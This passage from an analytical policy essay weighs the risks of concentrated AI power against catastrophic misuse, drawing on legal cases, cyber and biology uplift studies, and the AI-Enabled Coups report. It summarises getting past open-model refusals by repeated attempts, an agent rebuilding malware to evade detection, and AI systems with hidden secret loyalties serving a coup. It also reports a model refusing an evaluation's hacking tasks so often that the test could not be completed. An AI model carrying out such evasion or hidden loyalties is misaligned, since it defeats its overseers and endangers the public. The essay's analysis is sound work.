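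In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin accepted the retaliation claim. She rejected a test more lenient toward the government, which courts use when it disciplines its own employees or contractors, but found that Anthropic would have won under that test too. EFF (2026) welcomed the ruling but noted that she had left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech. Other developers can therefore learn little from the ruling about whether the government can restrict their models.

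It also depended on unusually good evidence, and officials can learn to hide their reasons for punishing a critic. A company that never criticises anybody has no retaliation claim, and the government can still restrict a critic if it would have imposed the same restriction anyway for a legitimate reason. The claim protects people who speak out about AI, not access to AI.

### No individual right against concentration

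Nobody has a constitutional right to a competitive AI industry, so a citizen could not have a licensing law struck down merely because it left three companies with all the best models and too much power. She would need a more specific complaint, such as that the law stopped her from speaking, that officials had taken something from her without fair procedure, or that an agency had done something Congress never authorised. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a preliminary survey of the constraints on model licensing, also identifies the First Amendment and administrative law as among the main limits on the government.

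Besides its speech claim, Anthropic won on due process and on the limits of the statute. The law allowed Hegseth to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. His ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic went much further, and the government's records did not show that officials had considered anything milder. The main claim Anthropic lost was that the government had violated the separation of powers. This was the closest Anthropic came to objecting to concentrated power as such, but the claim was about power within the government.

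Customers have still less constitutional protection against a company. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so even a sole provider can generally refuse a user because it dislikes her politics. Antitrust law can sometimes limit what a private monopoly does, but Congress created that protection and could narrow it.

The privacy argument had a firmer legal basis, although the courts never fully tested it. Fletcher wrote in her opinion that limits on encryption might infringe Fourth Amendment rights, as well as the rights to speak anonymously and to keep personal information private. She did not decide the question, but she could name the rights that each user might lose, which would be much harder for a judge asked to prevent concentration of power.

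This does not make the concentration argument wrong, since a policy can be unwise without being unlawful. But it means that opponents usually have to persuade legislators, who can consider harms to society that no single person can sue over.

### The right to compute

Some legislators have tried to create the missing individual right. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. The law covers private ownership and use of computational resources for lawful purposes, and its definition of those resources includes hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning. Any government restriction on that ownership or use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not a court thinks model weights are speech.

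The law still allows some regulation. It lists several interests that can count as compelling, including protecting people from fraud and harmful deepfakes, and it requires a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a template for other states. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed putting a similar right in the state constitution, where it would be harder to repeal than in a statute.

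The Montana act helps someone who runs a model at home, because she would no longer have to prove that a file of weights is speech, or that she uses it for speech. Officials would have to justify their restriction. But the phrase "lawful purposes" leaves room for argument, because a legislature can change what is lawful. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the act or make an exception to it, so the act is more useful against state agencies and local councils than against the legislature.

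The act's right to compute protects people from the government in roughly the way Coin Center wants, but it offers little to those who mainly fear companies concentrating power. It does not fund chip purchases, or require developers to publish weights or providers to keep customers. A large company that owns data centres could probably invoke the same right against a state safety law.

Montana's act also cannot block federal controls, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. If a county tried to ban open-weight models, a Montanan could use the act to defend the copy on her laptop, but she could not have used it to regain access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because the order came from the federal government and the weights were on Anthropic's servers.

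## Weighing concentrated power against catastrophic misuse

Opponents who cannot defeat an AI control in court have to convince legislators that concentrated power is more dangerous than whatever the control would prevent. This is the fourth premise of their argument, and they have defended it less than the other three. Coin Center supports it mainly with a general point about human fallibility. A legislator would want to know how much harm a particular control would prevent, how much it would raise the risk that somebody abuses power, and how bad each outcome would be.

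### Marginal risk

If a library book already explains how to make a poison, a model that gives the same explanation adds very little danger. What matters is the marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
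2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that people already have.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six had left something out. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and there was no good defence. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no attacker who had used an open model this way successfully, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. But they assumed that defenders would keep this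 advantage as models improved.

The estimate also depends on what one compares an open model with. It may add a lot of danger compared with a search engine, but less compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around. If someone else has already published an equally capable model, it adds hardly any. An American limit on releasing weights would therefore prevent little harm once a Chinese laboratory had published something as good. But if every government follows this reasoning, none will ever restrict anything.

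The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) weighed the marginal risks and benefits of publishing model weights in a report that President Biden had ordered. It considered restricting access to them, promoting openness, or monitoring the risks while preparing to respond. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time." Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's warning that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict perfectly how models would perform. The agency also admitted that it could offer little insight into future models, and it listed restrictions on access among the possible later responses. Its advice was reasonable for the models of July 2024 but is poor evidence about those of December 2026.

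### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability partly by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that, for tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time, this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two closed models then exceeded the trend. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that nobody was defending in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

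Open models have followed within months, and their safeguards barely slow attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often.

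In June 2026, American officials thought Mythos 5 was dangerous enough to keep from all foreigners. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model available for download by November had similar abilities on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest test. Even if the Commerce Department had left its order in place, the order would have kept this level of ability from foreigners for only about five months.

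Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds evidence from real attacks, describing operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking spy used AI agents that rebuilt his malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic says that lone operators were running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and it benefits when readers worry about AI without a provider's safeguards. The attackers used Claude, a closed model, so the cases show that AI helps attackers but not how much open weights add. Anthropic could at least ban the attackers' accounts, which would not stop someone running a downloaded copy of a model.

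Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn that open-weight models had reached the level of Mythos Preview without much visible harm. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October," then came to light. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the page.

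The 2024 judgement that open models add little cyber risk is therefore out of date. The damage so far looks expensive rather than catastrophic, and companies can repair much of it by fixing flaws and restoring systems. How long this remains true depends on whether defenders prepare in the months before each new ability becomes freely available.

### Novices in the laboratory

A biological attack could kill far more people, and nobody can protect the whole population overnight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best experiment on how much AI helps beginners. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the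 best AI models of the time without the usual safety filters.

In the trial, 5.2 percent of participants with AI completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a useful effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

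A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, weakens some readers' conclusion that the need for hands-on skill protects the public because a chatbot can't teach someone to work carefully with living cells. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI appeared to have chosen correctly. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and the others had often been given bad advice by the models. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

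Beginners already do much better on computer-based biology tasks when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. But computer tasks leave out the hardest practical steps. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, better advice from AI could matter a great deal even without improving anyone's laboratory technique.

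Anthropic found scientists in countries it does not serve using Claude for research that could make viruses more dangerous or lead to better treatments. It did not claim that they meant harm or that a biological threat was imminent. After it banned one platform that served such researchers, the operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for requests Claude would refuse. But the safeguards did limit a researcher studying dangerous changes to bird flu, who could get help only from some of Anthropic's weakest models.

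The 2025 trial alone would not justify a limit on releasing weights. But the later evidence makes it unwise to assume that a similar trial with models from late 2026 would produce the same result.

### A break-even calculation

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not provide a way to weigh an open model's benefits against its risks. To illustrate such a trade-off, suppose a control lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and raises the yearly chance of a lasting abuse of power by 0.05 points. If the catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, and the abuse as 200 because it might go on for decades, the control prevents an average of 0.2 units of harm a year and adds 0.1, so it is worth having. Modest changes to these illustrative numbers would reverse that conclusion.

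| Assumption | Fall in yearly chance of catastrophe | Rise in yearly chance of lasting abuse | Harm if abuse occurs | Harm prevented per year | Harm added per year | Is the control worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.20 points | 0.05 points | 200 units | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| An equally capable model is already public | 0.05 points | 0.05 points | 200 units | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
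| The same, but courts closely supervise the control | 0.05 points | 0.01 points | 200 units | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Abuse is ten times as bad as the catastrophe | 0.20 points | 0.05 points | 1,000 units | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |

With the starting probabilities, the control's expected harm equals its expected benefit if the abuse is four times as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities accurately enough to be sure whether a real control would do more good than harm. The table also leaves out the smaller crimes that a control might prevent and ordinary losses, such as higher prices for businesses and fewer private tools for activists.

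Because Congress can repeal a law but nobody can recall published weights, uncertainty is a good reason to prefer a temporary control, as long as people keep the power to repeal it. But opponents fear abuse in which a government or company becomes strong enough to prevent repeal, and then the control would be hard to reverse too.

People who distrusted forecasts had a reason to reject key escrow, because the loss of privacy was certain and only the benefit to the police was a forecast. With AI controls, both the catastrophe and the abuse of power are forecasts, so distrust of forecasts doesn't favour either side. Restricting the release of model weights does impose one certain loss, since people who want to download the model can't, but that loss is much smaller than the abuse of power that opponents fear.

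### How a control could protect liberty

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to think that weak controls now could leave people with less freedom later. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been useful or only moderately harmful, but one might be a "black ball", which by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If almost anyone could make a weapon that kills millions, somebody eventually would, because a few of the world's billions of people want to.

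Bostrom thinks today's world could not cope with such an invention, because the police cannot reliably stop individuals from doing something terrible in secret and governments cannot reliably cooperate when each has an incentive to defect. To be safe from every black ball, humanity would need to fix both problems. He calls this a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

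This argument can support a limited control on a few companies, though civil libertarians usually read it as an argument for a police state. Suppose a future open-weight model could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Once it was on millions of laptops, the government could try to watch everyone who might use it, or search computers for copies. If a regulator had tested the model and stopped its release, officials would only have had to supervise one developer and guard one set of weights. Somebody who cares about privacy should prefer stopping the release, provided the regulator's judgement was sound.

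A catastrophe would probably also lead to harsher laws than a careful legislature would pass beforehand. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the NSA later relied on it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models because of a jailbreak, before anyone had reported an attack that used it. Officials might demand stricter controls after an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people.

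This argument is serious, but unless it requires evidence about the particular control, it could justify any restriction, because any restriction looks mild beside an imagined dictatorship. If a control fails to prevent the catastrophe, people will live under both the restriction and the emergency powers, and officials will already have the machinery to enforce them. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that some of the best defences against a biological attack may come later in the chain of steps leading to it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce dangerous sequences, which also protects people against attackers who don't use AI.

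### How concentrated power could be the catastrophe

A small group that controlled the best AI might commit the worst misuse, though the calculation treats misuse and abuse of power as separate dangers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than top human experts could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Those people could be leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials.

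*AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can ignore an order or leak it. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of people. The report identifies three ways this could lead to a coup:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
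- Someone could train an AI system to have a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve a government or company while working for that person.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

If this is right, it supports the fourth premise of the case against AI controls much better than complaints about prices or refusals do. A successful coup could leave a population with no way to recover its freedom, and an AI workforce would have no reason to turn against its ruler. That harm might justify the table's figure of 1,000 units, or a higher one. But the argument is still a forecast about systems that could replace most of an army and a bureaucracy, and nobody has observed such a coup.

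But the remedies make the report hard to use as an argument against AI controls in general. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier AI with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one independent provider. Several of these measures control developers, and others restrain the state. The remedies do not include publishing every model's weights, and sharing a system with several chosen organisations is very different from giving it to the public.

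Publishing weights would help with some of these dangers. Outsiders could search a published model for secret loyalties, although according to the report these are hard to detect. But publishing weights would not stop a president from building an AI army or reveal a model that a company kept for its own staff. A rule requiring the company to disclose that model to an inspector might do more.

### Equal weights and unequal computing power

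Access to the same model may not make people more equal, because a model's results depend on how much computing power its user can afford. People who want to publish weights as a check on the powerful assume that it will. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack and found that they would probably have done better with more. Recent models benefited most from a larger allowance.

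Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Mythos Preview completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower," in 3 of 10 tries. If each try has an independent 30 percent chance of success, an attacker with enough computing power for ten tries has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 30 percent for a single try. Against a real network, the advantage would be smaller because the defenders might notice the first failure. Even so, giving a citizen with a laptop the same model weights as a government with a data centre would not make them evenly matched. Kapoor and colleagues think that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in computing hardware, which matters more as an attacker's success depends more on computing power.

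Powerful people can also use open models. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and could produce a dossier on any telephone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform ran on local models, so the ban did not stop it. Local models can protect activists from companies, but they also freed Mali's government from dependence on a foreign company and its rules, and gave it more power over Malians.

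Still, people can check a powerful actor without being equally powerful. A journalist can use a modest model to search a million leaked documents, and a software company can fix a flaw once and stop every attacker who planned to use it. AISI's cost figures for running models suggest that small organisations can afford much of this work. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Wide access to models therefore helps people expose abuses and repair weaknesses, but there is little reason to expect it to help them win a direct conflict with someone who has a thousand times as much computing power.

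### Which controls the argument defeats

The fourth premise doesn't hold for AI controls in general, because some add very little to anyone's power and others reduce it. Duties on large developers to disclose risks, protect their weights and admit independent auditors remain justified despite the argument at almost any level of danger. Davidson and colleagues' warning is a reason to strengthen these duties. Short, compulsory tests before release also remain justified, because a legislator can't learn a model's marginal risk without testing it. The tests would become objectionable if officials could extend them indefinitely or keep the standards secret.

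The argument is much stronger against a secret or open-ended power to shut models down. Congress could instead grant a power with published standards, an expiry date and court review, which would prevent nearly as much harm and be harder to abuse. Only an emergency lasting days could justify shutting a model down before explaining why.

Export controls on chips are a harder case. Someone who fears concentrated power might support them to keep computing power away from an authoritarian state, even if the controls strengthened American companies. Whether to support them depends on which government or company is the greater threat, and the argument against concentration does not settle that.

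A blanket ban on publishing or possessing model weights would clearly do more harm than good. It would cover models that add almost no danger and take away the public's main alternative to closed services, and enforcing a ban on possession would require searching people's computers. A limit on only the models best at hacking is harder to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available, so stopping an American company from publishing an equally capable model would achieve little. For a much more capable model, a delay of a few months while companies fixed the flaws it could find would be easier to defend than a permanent ban.

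The argument about concentrated power fails against a release limit if good tests show that a model would let many untrained people make a pandemic virus and nobody has published an equally capable model. The 2025 trial's result falls far short of this. If most beginners with AI succeeded in a new trial and hardly any without it did, the case for keeping that model's weights private would be very strong, even though doing so would give a few companies more power.
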